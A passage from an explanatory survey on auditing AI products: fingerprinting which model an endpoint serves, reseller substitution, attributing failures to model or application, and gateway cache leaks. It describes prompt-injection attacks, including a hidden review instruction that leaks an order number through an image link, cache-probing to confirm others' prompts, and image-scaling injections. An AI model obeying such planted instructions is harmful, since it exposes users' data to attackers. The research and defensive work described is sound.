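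A match shows that the endpoint's answers are consistent with the claimed model, but it does not rule out every other model. If the test wrongly accepts 7.3% of impostors, then on average about 12 of the 164 other models in the survey would also pass as the claimed one.

These error rates also come from favourable conditions, because Bruckner's same-model comparisons used answers collected over the same period from the same mix of hosts. When the comparison was between two hosts serving the same model, the median distance rose from 0.140 to 0.227.

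The test also needs more control over the model than a visitor to a shop's website has. Bruckner set the system prompt and the temperature, turned off reasoning, and left out models that always reason before they answer. The method therefore suits API endpoints better than finished products.

### Three methods that cope with more or less interference

*LLMmap*, an early method from 2024, sends eight fixed questions and passes the replies to a trained classifier. Pasquini and colleagues reported that it distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, even under varied system prompts.

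LLMmap has done worse in some later tests. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) compared methods on 12 hidden models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidate models. LLMmap ranked the right model first 36.6% of the time. Its questions are also easy to spot. A jailbreak filter rejected four of the eight questions, and a filter for irrelevant questions rejected 133 of 144 combinations of question and product.

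AdaptPrint, Li and colleagues' own method, asks questions that suit the product. For a shop's assistant, it might ask which of several jackets suits a particular trip. It then compares the product with each candidate model in three ways:

- The candidate answers the same question.
- The candidate receives the beginning of the product's answer and continues it.
- The product and the candidate both answer a follow-up question about the product's first answer.

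The second comparison works because a model tends to assign higher probability to its own text than other models do. Giving the candidates part of the product's answer also exposes them to some of the hidden system prompt's influence. With three starting questions, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first 80.6% of the time. It can also return "none of these" if the top two candidates' scores are too close, though this rejects some correct identifications.

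*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies models by asking questions at the edge of their knowledge. Most models get common facts right, and a model's answers about very obscure facts vary between attempts. The method uses facts in between, for which one model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while others often give a different one. For example, GPT-5.4 consistently gave the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane as 126 °C. In a test of four models, each repeated 84% to 93% of its own earlier answers to such questions, while the others matched those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

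The researcher collects the questions from the official API, asks them again to measure how often the model changes its answer, and then sends them to the suspect endpoint. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer to 1.3% of 224 questions, or about three. Because the true rate could be higher than the measured one, Fang and colleagues use the upper end of a 99% confidence bound, about 4.4% here. An audit using all 224 questions would then flag the endpoint at 16 or more mismatches, because an endpoint serving the genuine model would produce that many less than 5% of the time.

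This method detected all 155 substitutions in which the substitute was cheaper than the claimed model or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of endpoints that served the claimed model, or in 28 more with newly collected questions. With no false alarms in 44 checks, the false-alarm rate is probably below about 7% (three divided by 44) under those conditions.

| | LLMmap | KBF | AdaptPrint |
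|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text replies, and a classifier trained on known models | Text replies, and the claimed model's official API | Text replies, and access to every candidate model |
| Cost of one check | 8 queries | 100 to 700 questions, up to ten per query; at most $0.67 | 6 queries to the product and 15 to each candidate; about $0.04 |
| Varied system prompts | 46 of 60 substitutions detected, with 19 false alarms in 30 honest checks | 60 of 60 detected, with no false alarms in 30 | Right model first in 80.6% of cases |
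| Fine-tuned or otherwise modified models | Right parent first for 5 of 22 | Accepted all 9 hosted copies that stored the weights less precisely; no tests of fine-tuned models | Right parent first in 8 of 12 tests |

The figures in each row come from different experiments. Fang and colleagues ran the system-prompt tests of LLMmap and KBF, which compared a rival with their own method. The 5 of 22 result comes from *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which also presents a competing method. AdaptPrint's 12 tests involved only two fine-tuned models, both based on Llama 3.1 8B, at six randomness settings each.

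AdaptPrint looks the most practical of the three for a shop's assistant that refuses irrelevant questions. KBF suits products that answer general questions. It raised no false alarms when Fang and colleagues sent its questions through the coding assistants Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, even though these add their own long system prompts.

### Testing whether an endpoint matches reference weights

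Sometimes the researcher knows which model an endpoint should serve and wants to check whether anyone has altered that model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for this. An open model's weights are public, so the researcher can run a trusted copy and compare its outputs with the endpoint's.

The researcher sends 25 prompts to both, collecting an average of ten completions per prompt from each. The test then compares pairs of completions of the same prompt and counts how many characters match, position by position. If both sources run the same model, two completions from different sources should be about as similar as two from the same source. The test statistic is:

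*D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × *S*(reference, endpoint)

*S* is the average similarity. If the values are 0.20, 0.22 and 0.19, *D* is 0.04. To check whether that is unusually large, the researcher calculates *D* many times for pairs of batches from the trusted copy. The endpoint fails if its *D* is larger than nearly all of these values.

In simulations, the test caught a median of 77.4% of altered models. The alterations included quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and watermarking, which adds a hidden pattern to the text. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per check, and 11 failed.

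A failed equality test shows that the outputs differ, but it doesn't identify the model or the cause, which could be quantisation, a fault in the sampling code, a different model or an unknown system prompt. When Fang and colleagues added system prompts and other product settings to honest endpoints, 29 of 30 failed the test because their outputs had changed, even though the models were the same. Equality tests therefore work best when the researcher controls everything the model reads.

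With a closed model, the researcher has no weights to run, so they have to use the official API as the reference. The provider can change that reference without notice.

### Audits of substituted models in 2026

Some resellers offer access to closed models in countries where the providers do not sell it, without explaining where their answers come from. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services "shadow APIs". They found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. From September to December 2025, they tested 24 endpoints: eight models on each of three popular services.

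LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints to a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but at an unusually large distance. In a test with known models, LLMmap had a false-positive rate of 3% and a false-negative rate of 5%. At that false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 correctly advertised endpoints on average.

Some of the 11 mismatches may not have been real substitutions. Fang and colleagues measured a much higher false-alarm rate for LLMmap, 5 in 16, using different models and only eight queries. In two of the 11 mismatches, LLMmap identified a larger model from the same family as the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which would normally cost the reseller more. On two services, it matched the endpoint sold as GPT-5 to the small open model GLM-4-9B, yet the endpoint scored only 2 to 8 percentage points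 below the official score on a hard mathematics test. A model that small would probably have done much worse, so LLMmap may have detected a difference but named the wrong model.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint on all three resellers' services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% on the official API to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. Under one jailbreak method, the official API's replies scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers' about 0.67, so a security researcher using a reseller would have underestimated how harmful the official API's replies could be.

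Fang and colleagues checked 42 endpoints on eleven reseller platforms and flagged 12, when they would expect about two flags by chance at their threshold. Ten of the 12 were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the audit. Seven platforms sold these models at both a low and a higher price. The audit flagged five of the seven lower-priced Opus endpoints but only one of the seven higher-priced ones. This pattern fits platforms substituting other models to save money, although the audit could not establish the cause.

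In the survey, Bruckner found a distance of 0.141 between an open Qwen model and the endpoint for Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model. That is almost exactly the median distance between two batches from one model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and does not accuse anyone of fraud. A company can legitimately build its own product on an open model.

### Close relatives, routers and providers that adapt

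Related models are the hardest to tell apart. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the equality test nearly always detected when one model replaced another, but it detected a switch between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time. Methods that compare weights directly are nearly perfect, but text is less distinctive because, according to Shao and colleagues, much of the information about the weights is lost on the way to the output.

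Further training can also hide a model's relationship to the one it was built from. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but Bruckner found that its answers were closer to Qwen's than to those of any Llama model. KBF can miss a substitute that is stronger than the advertised model, because the substitute may be able to answer every question that the advertised model can. Fang and colleagues missed 13 of 85 substitutes that cost more than the advertised model, and ten of those 13 were sold as the small GPT-4.1-nano.

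A router that switches between models can cause methods that assume a single model to fail. Suppose an endpoint should serve Model A from the earlier example, but the router sends 10% of requests to Model B. The endpoint then answers 42 in 95% of cases and 37 in 5%. Its distance from Model A is about 0.025, compared with 0.311 if every request went to Model B. In Bruckner's survey, the median distance between two halves of one model's answers to a single probe was 0.075, so this difference would be indistinguishable from noise.

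Fang and colleagues adapted KBF to detect partial substitution by sending every question twice. In simulations with eight pairs of models, this method detected substitution 95% of the time once the router sent enough requests to the substitute. The share needed ranged from 15% to 55%, depending on the pair. The simulations chose these requests at random, but a router that chooses by topic might send all the probes to one model and most customers' questions to another. Researchers with their own account on a gateway such as OpenRouter can sometimes select a specific host and turn off fallbacks, but a visitor to a shop's website cannot.

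A dishonest provider may also recognise the probes and send only those to the genuine model. Fixed sets such as LLMmap's eight questions are the easiest to recognise. Fang and colleagues' method can generate new questions for each audit. They also tried four other formats, including ordinary questions sent one at a time, and with each one they still detected all ten substitutions they tested. Bruckner expects everyday requests to still work when reworded, but has not tested this.

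Besides filtering, a provider can adapt a cheaper model to pass fingerprint checks, as Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) show in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*. A pass is therefore weak evidence of which model is behind the product when the provider has both a reason to cheat and the skill to do it.

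## How do researchers work out which layer is at fault?

A product's failure rate depends on all its layers. To find out how much one layer contributes, researchers keep the inputs the same, replace that layer and measure the failure rate again.

The company that runs a product can look for a fault by changing very small parts of the system. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI looked for the cause with ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. The company traced the replies to a few lines of outdated instructions, which an update had added by mistake 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Outsiders could not have run these experiments because they could not edit Grok's instructions.

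An outsider usually has to replace something larger:

| Replacement | If the failure rate stays about the same | If the failure rate drops sharply |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's API and a reconstructed context, instead of the product | The model and serving layer can produce the failure without the application's code | The application contributes, or the reconstruction is wrong |
| Another model under the same application | The application may be the cause, or both models may share a weakness | The first model contributes, though the application may be necessary too |
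| A simulated tool instead of the real one | The failure does not need the real tool's code | The real tool or its data contributes, or the simulation is unrealistic |
| Another account | One account's settings or history are probably not the cause | The account's memory, permissions or routing may contribute |
| A minimal prompt | The failure does not need the rest of the text | Something in the removed text contributes, and the tester can restore it piece by piece |

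Not all of these methods are possible for every product. The first requires knowing which model the product uses, which researchers can learn from its documentation or by fingerprinting. Outsiders can rarely change the model inside someone else's product, although the talking bear Kumma let its owners choose between models.

### An invented example

Suppose a shop's assistant uses a search tool to find customer reviews, and its chat window loads any image that an answer links to. On a test copy of the shop, a researcher adds a review with a hidden instruction. It tells the model to put the visitor's order number in the address of an image on the researcher's server. The researcher then runs four tests, with these invented results:

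| Test | Leaks |
|---|---|
| The product | 18 of 40 (45%) |
| The same model through the API, with a reconstructed context and a simulated search tool | 17 of 40 (42.5%) |
| A second model, with the same context and simulated tool | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| The product, with outbound links blocked | 0 of 40 |

The second and third tests have no browser, so the researcher counts a leak whenever the answer contains the image's address with the order number in it.

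The first two rates look almost identical, but 40 tries are too few to establish that. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two measured rates and *n* is the number of tries in each test, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

This gives a difference of 2.5 points, plus or minus about 22, so the product's true leak rate could be anywhere from 19 points lower than the reconstruction's to 24 points higher. The researcher can say that the model often leaks the number without the shop's code, but can't say that the code makes no difference. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would take about 190 tries per test, and narrowing it to 5 would take about 760.

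The two models differ by 37.5 points, with an interval from roughly 21 to 54, so the choice of model clearly matters even with so few tries.

In the last test, no data reaches the researcher's server in forty tries. That would normally show only that the leak rate is below about 7%. The researcher has stronger evidence here because the answers still include the image's address about as often as before, but the network log shows that the browser no longer requests the image.

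Nothing would have leaked if the model had ignored the review or if the chat window had refused to load the image, so both the model and the application are necessary causes of these leaks. The same was true of the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot.

### Why blame doesn't divide neatly

The researcher could also block links in the reconstruction, which gives four combinations of model and application:

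| | Links allowed | Links blocked | Effect of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 42.5% | 0% | −42.5 points |
| Second model | 5% | 0% | −5 points |
| Effect of changing the model | −37.5 points | 0 points | |

Blocking links removes 42.5 points of risk with the first model but only 5 with the second. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one layer depends on another.

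It also means that the model's share of the blame depends on which change the shop makes first. The new model appears to account for 37.5 of the 42.5 points if the shop changes the model before blocking links, but for none of them if it blocks links first.

Researchers have also found in real tests that both layers matter. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) attacked agents based on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets a model operate a computer. When they kept OpenClaw and changed the model, data theft succeeded in 0% of cases with GPT-5.4-Mini and 20% with Kimi-K2.5. When they kept Kimi-K2.5 and replaced OpenClaw with KimiClaw, a service the model's developer built on OpenClaw, the success rate for spreading to other computers on the network rose from 8.33% to 66.67%. They conclude that the risk has a "dual origin".

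But their tests were small. The last two percentages would fit one and eight successes out of 12, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. The 20% for data theft is much weaker evidence, because it could be as few as one success out of five. KimiClaw also differs from plain OpenClaw in several ways, including a keyword filter on its website, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

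*Agent-Fence* (2026) similarly compared eight agent designs while holding the model and tasks fixed. The average rate of security failures ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT. Designs with access to more tools or more retries tended to fail more often.

The same application can make one model safer and another less safe. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work. One scaffold, map-reduce, divides a question among several calls to the model and combines the results. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so an average over the two models would show almost no effect.

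Map-reduce also usually removed the answer options from the test's multiple-choice questions before passing them on. Gringras found in a separate experiment that switching between multiple-choice and open questions could change safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. Anyone who replaces a layer should therefore check what text reaches the model before and after the change.

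### Origin, harm and repair

"Which layer is at fault?" can mean "Where does the behaviour arise?", "What makes it harmful?" or "Who can fix it most easily?"

In the invented example, the behaviour arises in the model, which follows an instruction in a review. It becomes harmful because the application gives the model an order number and then loads images from any server.

The cheapest repair is probably in the application, where the shop or its vendor could block outside images with a few lines of code. The provider would have to retrain the model, which would probably only make the leak rarer. However, retraining could help every product that uses the model, while blocking images protects only one. If 500 products had the same weakness, repairing each one separately might cost more than a single repair by the provider.

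Two studies tested whether a control in the application can work regardless of the model. *SecureGARD* (2026) kept one such control fixed and changed the model. Attacks succeeded 0% of the time with all five models, but the share of tasks that the agents completed under attack ranged from 28.0% to 69.8%. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes between an attack causing the model to request an action and the application authorising that action. Its control, SARA, blocks unauthorised requests and substantially reduced successful attacks with all four models on two benchmarks. Some models could not recover after a blocked request and completed fewer tasks, so the control's effect on task completion depends partly on the model.

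These results support changing the application to prevent harmful actions, even when the behaviour comes from the model. But *SecureGARD* used the same set of attacks for every model, and earlier work on prompt injection defences found that a control that stops a fixed set of attacks can fail against attacks designed to defeat it.

### Threat snapshots and the b3 benchmark

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster way to compare how much each model contributes than building a complete agent for every one. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the application has to send it everything it needs each time. Researchers can therefore freeze an agent just before one call, insert an attack into the text about to be sent, and give the same text to any model.

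A threat snapshot captures an agent at a single moment. It records what the agent is doing, the full text the model would receive, where the attack enters, and a rule for scoring the output from 0 to 1. In one snapshot, a travel-planning agent has just read several websites, one of which contains the attack. The score depends on how much of the attacker's phishing link appears in the itinerary.

Their benchmark, b3, covers ten invented agents at three levels of defence:

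- The first level has a system prompt with minimal security instructions.
- The second has a more detailed system prompt and, where relevant, more harmless text around the attack.
- The third adds a judge to the first level, using the same model that is under test.

The attacks came from an online game in which 947 people tried to break the agents. Each player faced one of seven models, chosen at random. The players wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) succeeded. Bazinska and colleagues reran the successful ones on all seven models and kept the seven best for each agent at each level, 210 in total.

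Each agent therefore has 21 attacks. The benchmark runs all of them at each of the three levels, five times each, which produces 3,150 scores per model. A model's vulnerability score is the average:

*V* = (1/3,150) × Σ *s*

Here *s* is the score for one output. Partial successes also add to the total, so a *V* of 0.3 does not mean that 30% of attacks succeeded.

The researchers tested 34 models, some both with and without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning was the most secure. Reasoning made most models more secure, but it made two of the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, more vulnerable. Bazinska and colleagues note that this overall benefit contradicts the conclusions from Gray Swan's spring 2025 competition. Without reasoning, larger models were no more secure than smaller ones from the same family.

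More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked 8th and 14th in security. The rankings also changed with the type of attack, so a model that resists attacks typed by a user may be a poor choice for an agent that reads untrusted documents.

Closed models generally did better than open ones on b3, but this comparison mixes two layers. The researchers tested open models directly, while providers of closed models usually add filters that outsiders cannot remove, so the closed models' scores reflect the provider's whole service rather than the weights alone.

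The benchmark has other limits:

- It does not measure how useful or fast a model is.
- It tests a single call to the model. It can show what happens after an agent retrieves a poisoned document, but not how likely the agent is to retrieve it.
- Its attacks are fixed, and the strongest ones are not public, so other researchers cannot fully reproduce the published scores.

The researchers checked whether their choice of attacks had determined the ranking. They removed each attack from the score of the model it was written against, and the ranking did not change. When they used a language model to adapt the attacks to ten new snapshots, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.75, where 1 means an identical order.

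They also suggest using several snapshots for a multi-step attack and taking the lowest score as a lower bound on the total risk. That could overstate the risk. If the scores were success rates of 50% and 40% for two independent steps, the whole attack would succeed only 20% of the time.

### When outsiders cannot separate the layers

A hidden filter can make very different models look the same. Suppose a model obeys an injected instruction with probability *m*, and a filter independently stops a fraction *f* of the resulting leaks. The outsider observes only:

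leak rate = *m* × (1 − *f*)

A leak rate of 45% could come from a model that obeys 45% of the time with no filter, or from one that obeys 90% of the time with a filter that stops half the leaks. More tries would give a more precise leak rate but would not show which combination of model and filter produced it. To find out, the researcher needs to observe or remove one of the layers.

An error message sometimes reveals a filter. When *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested questions about Taiwan, some requests to Qwen3 Max returned an HTTP 400 error (a rejected request) instead of an answer. This suggests that a filter stopped them before they reached the model. The study sent its requests through OpenRouter, so the error code alone does not show which company ran the filter.

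With an open model, researchers can remove the provider's filters by running the weights themselves. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) did this with DeepSeek's R1 in *R1dacted* and collected about 10,000 questions that it still refused or answered with a standard political statement, so at least part of the censorship is in the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's official app adds filters that interrupt or overwrite answers. The same paper calls the boundary between weights and filters "empirically opaque" for closed models.

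An unknown system prompt causes a similar problem. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and their APIs. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs. The researchers then added publicly circulating copies of the chatbots' system prompts to the API requests. This made the API's answers almost as inconsistent as the website's, but the average accuracy gap, regardless of direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points.

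The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the websites may have used different versions of the models, so the experiment cannot rule out the system prompt as a cause of the gap. It shows that a researcher who reconstructs a context from public information may miss something important. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) notes that a product may also add memories from the user's earlier chats to the context.

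Sometimes the combinations of model and scaffold needed to separate their effects do not exist. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public results from a test of coding agents. Differences between models seemed to explain 53% of the variation in ability, and differences between scaffolds 38%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data could not clearly separate the two. In the 35 results where models and scaffolds overlapped, the model's share rose to 81% and the scaffold's fell to 14%, though the model's true share could be anywhere from 54% to 93%. These figures concern coding ability rather than security, but the same problem arises when a model is available in only one product.

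A provider's update during the test can also look like the effect of replacing a layer. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers can make such updates without changing the API's address. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint a single letter and recorded the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint would have about a 3% chance of changing during a two-week test.

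The real risk may be higher, because the researchers counted only large shifts. Their method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. When they asked providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two others declined to give details.

Researchers can reduce this risk by alternating between the original and the replacement instead of finishing one before starting the other. Wang, Baumann and colleagues prepared each question in every system, then submitted them all within seconds. This prevents a difference in timing from creating a false result, but an update to only one of the systems still can.

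Several changes at once can confuse even the company that made them. In 2026, Anthropic made three changes in about six weeks that harmed Claude Code, each affecting different users at different times. Together they looked like a general decline in quality, which the company's own tests did not reproduce at first. Two unrelated experiments made the memory bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

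## Which flaws arise between the application and the model?

A flaw in the gateway or the serving layer can leak text or spoil answers even if the application and the model both work correctly.

### How a cache can reveal a prompt

Before a language model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt. For each token, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. In most chat models, these numbers depend only on the token and the text before it. If two prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens, the serving layer can therefore store their keys and values from the first prompt and reuse them for the second. This technique, called prompt caching, saves so much computing that OpenAI discounts reused tokens by up to 95%.

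Caching lets the reply start sooner without changing how the model writes its answer. This can leak information if customers share a cache. For example, a rival who has found what may be the shop's system prompt could send it to the same model. An unusually fast reply would suggest that someone else had recently sent the same text, and that the copy is therefore probably genuine.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this leak. They compared 250 response times for new prompts, which should miss the cache, with 250 for prompts whose beginning another request had just sent, which should hit it. Their null hypothesis was that both sets of times came from the same distribution, as they would without caching. They tested this with the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two sets:

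*D* = max over *t* of [*F*_hit(*t*) − *F*_miss(*t*)]

*F*_hit(*t*) is the share of expected hits that arrived within *t* seconds, and *F*_miss(*t*) is the same for expected misses. If 70% of the hits but only 30% of the misses arrive within 0.4 seconds, *D* is at least 0.4. With *n* times in each set, the probability of such a large gap under the null hypothesis is roughly:

*p* ≈ e^(−*nD*²)

The audit required *p* to be below 10⁻⁸. With 250 timings in each set, that takes a gap of about 27 percentage points. This threshold makes false alarms very unlikely, but the test can miss a cache that saves little time or that only some requests reach.

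Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. At seven of them, one customer's request could match cached text that another customer had sent. After the researchers disclosed this, at least five providers made changes. According to Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, providers now restrict cache sharing to a single account, such as an organisation or a project.

### CacheProbe

Restricting the cache to one account protects customers only if they have separate accounts. A gateway such as OpenRouter normally sends many customers' requests to a provider under its own credentials, so the provider sees them all as one customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested whether this brings the leak back.

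Fahey compared three ways to reach the same providers: directly, through OpenRouter with its pooled credentials, and through OpenRouter with the customers' own provider keys. He tested each with one account and with two. The prompts were 4,096 random letters, and each probe matched the first 3,891 tokens of a prompt that a simulated victim had just sent. For each combination, Fahey collected 250 pairs of hits and misses, alternating between hits and misses so that network delays would affect both equally.

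Fahey counted caching as detected if the timing test gave a *p* below 10⁻⁸, or if more than half of the replies reported cached tokens covering over 90% of the shared text. The results for two different customers were:

| Provider | *p*, direct access | *p*, OpenRouter's credentials | *p*, customers' own keys | Hits reported with OpenRouter's credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | 0.0083 | 0.0017 | 0.69 | 100% |
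| Fireworks | 0.61 | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.61 | Not available |
| OpenAI | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 4.8% |

Neither method detected cache sharing between customers when they had direct access or used their own keys. Caching worked within a single account in all three set-ups, so a missing or broken cache does not explain these negative results.

The evidence is different for each provider. For Fireworks, it comes from timing: expected hits took 0.386 seconds on average and misses 0.428. For Groq, it comes entirely from the reported token counts. Groq's timing results with direct access and with pooled credentials were similar, and neither came close to the threshold. (Fahey's text gives the direct *p*-values as 0.13 to 0.69, which does not match Groq's 0.0083 in the results table.)

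OpenAI's hit rate of 4.8% (12 hits in 250 requests) is far below Fahey's own 50% criterion, although the paper concludes that all three providers showed sharing. The criterion seems too strict here, because two random prompts would almost never share thousands of letters. There were also no hits when the customers used OpenAI directly. If hits were equally likely in both set-ups, all 12 would fall on the OpenRouter side only about once in 4,000 times.

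The leak was probably real but small. When both requests came from the same OpenRouter customer, more than half hit the cache, so something kept most requests from different customers apart. OpenAI stores caches on individual machines, so the two customers' requests may often have reached different machines, but Fahey did not test this.

Fahey told OpenRouter about the findings on November 14, 2025, and sent a draft of the paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the private code. Fahey sent an invitation but got no response.

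Three weeks before that first report, Clark (2025) explained in *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?* why OpenRouter does not count automatic caching as keeping customers' data, and argued that recovering a prompt from the stored numbers would be very difficult. But an attacker who shares the cache can confirm a guessed prompt from a cache hit alone, without recovering anything from those numbers.

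### Tracing the leak to the shared credential

Fahey concluded that the pooled credentials caused the sharing. But Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *KeyPooling* that when customers switch to their own keys, the route, available capacity and request scheduling may change too. They therefore ran five open-source gateways themselves and changed one part of the customer's identity at a time, keeping the prompt, schedule and model the same.

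Their basic test uses four requests from two customers, Alice and Bob. *P* is a long random prompt, *P′* is an unrelated one, and *h* is the number of cached tokens that the provider reports:

| Request | Cached tokens if they share a cache | Cached tokens if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sends *P* | 0 | 0 |
| Bob sends *P* | *h* | 0 |
| Alice sends *P* again | *h* | *h* |
| Bob sends *P′* | 0 | 0 |

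Alice's repeat shows that the cache is working, and Bob's unrelated prompt shows that his account does not report hits for everything.

None of the five gateways gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. When two customers shared a credential, all five gateways let one read the other's cache, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A label that separated the customers at the provider closed the leak, but a second gateway further along the path could reopen it by overwriting the label. These results are much stronger evidence about the cause than CacheProbe's comparison.

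Sun and colleagues also tested OpenRouter and found reads between accounts for 12 of 28 model labels. Those 12 labels carried 33.7% of the eligible traffic, so the problem was still common in their tests, which were published nine months after Fahey's first report.

Even a short private message can be vulnerable in a cache that stores only long prompts, as most do. Coding assistants such as Claude Code place thousands of tokens of public instructions before the user's text, which makes the whole prompt long enough to cache. An attacker can copy those instructions and then guess what follows.

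Gu and colleagues had not managed to extract prompts in practice. On one live route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive positions of a test prompt that they had planted from another account. The hidden text carried 16 bits of information, so guessing it all at once could take up to 65,536 attempts. If each position has four options and the attacker can confirm positions one at a time, 32 guesses are enough. Real attacks need more requests because the attacker's own guesses also enter the cache and can look like hits. They also need a route that stays the same and reports precise token counts.

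A gateway cannot easily keep its customers' caches separate by opening more accounts. Anthropic separates caches by workspace on its own API, but limits an organisation to 100 workspaces. OpenAI separates them by organisation. A large gateway therefore needs the provider to accept a separate label for each customer. Sun and colleagues estimate that applying these labels only after the shared public instructions would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

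The prompt cache key, a setting in OpenAI's API, could be used to separate customers' caches. Fahey considered it only a hint about which machine should handle a request, but OpenAI's documentation now describes separate keys as a way to "help prevent cache-hit probing" between an application's customers. OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching* explains how the gateway keeps a conversation with the same provider, but it does not mention separating customers' caches or announce a fix. OpenRouter can already pass on some information about its customers. Its *User Tracking* describes sending a hashed user identity to providers that require one, so that one person's abuse does not get a whole account blocked.

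Sun and Xiao want to isolate every request, even from others in the same account, because an attacker may have stolen a key or hijacked an AI agent. Their experimental system lets requests reuse one another's work but delays each reply until it would have arrived without the cache. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty), the delay reduced an attacker's advantage from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07. The system kept up to 98% of the throughput of an unprotected shared cache. The provider also has to bill cache hits as misses and hide them from the reported token counts, or the customer could still detect them without timing replies.

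### Text that appears when an image shrinks

The software around a model can also change an input before the model receives it. Many products shrink large images, and Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025) describes how an attacker can hide instructions in an image that become readable only in the smaller copy. The model then receives a prompt injection that the user can't see in the original image.

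This works because a shrinking algorithm may ignore most of the original pixels. Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest method, keeps one pixel from each small area. If it reduces an image from 4,000 × 4,000 pixels to 400 × 400, it keeps one pixel in 100. An attacker who changes those pixels controls the entire smaller image but alters just 1% of the original. Bicubic scaling calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones but gives some of them much more weight. Trail of Bits changed the heavily weighted pixels in dark parts of a picture so that shrinking it turned the background red and made black text visible.

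Xiao, Chen and colleagues had already described image-scaling attacks in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), when the main targets were image-recognition systems that required a fixed image size. With a language model, the hidden image can contain instructions, and the model may have tools to carry them out.

The attacker has to know which scaling algorithm the product uses, and even the same algorithm can work differently in different software libraries. Trail of Bits fingerprinted the algorithms with test images containing checkerboards, circles, stripes and slanted edges, which each algorithm distorts in its own way. For example, nearest-neighbour scaling halves the width and height of a checkerboard of single black and white pixels by keeping every second pixel in each direction, so the result is all black or all white. An algorithm that averages neighbouring pixels produces grey.

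The attack worked on Google's Gemini command-line tool, the Gemini website, Gemini's API through another command-line program, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI assistant from another company. Trail of Bits believes many more products are vulnerable but gives no success rate for any of them.

In the demonstration on Gemini's command-line tool, an uploaded image made the model send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker. The attack worked only because scaling the image revealed the instructions, the model followed them, and the application ran the tool calls without asking the user. The application didn't ask because a default configuration for the automation service Zapier approved every call.

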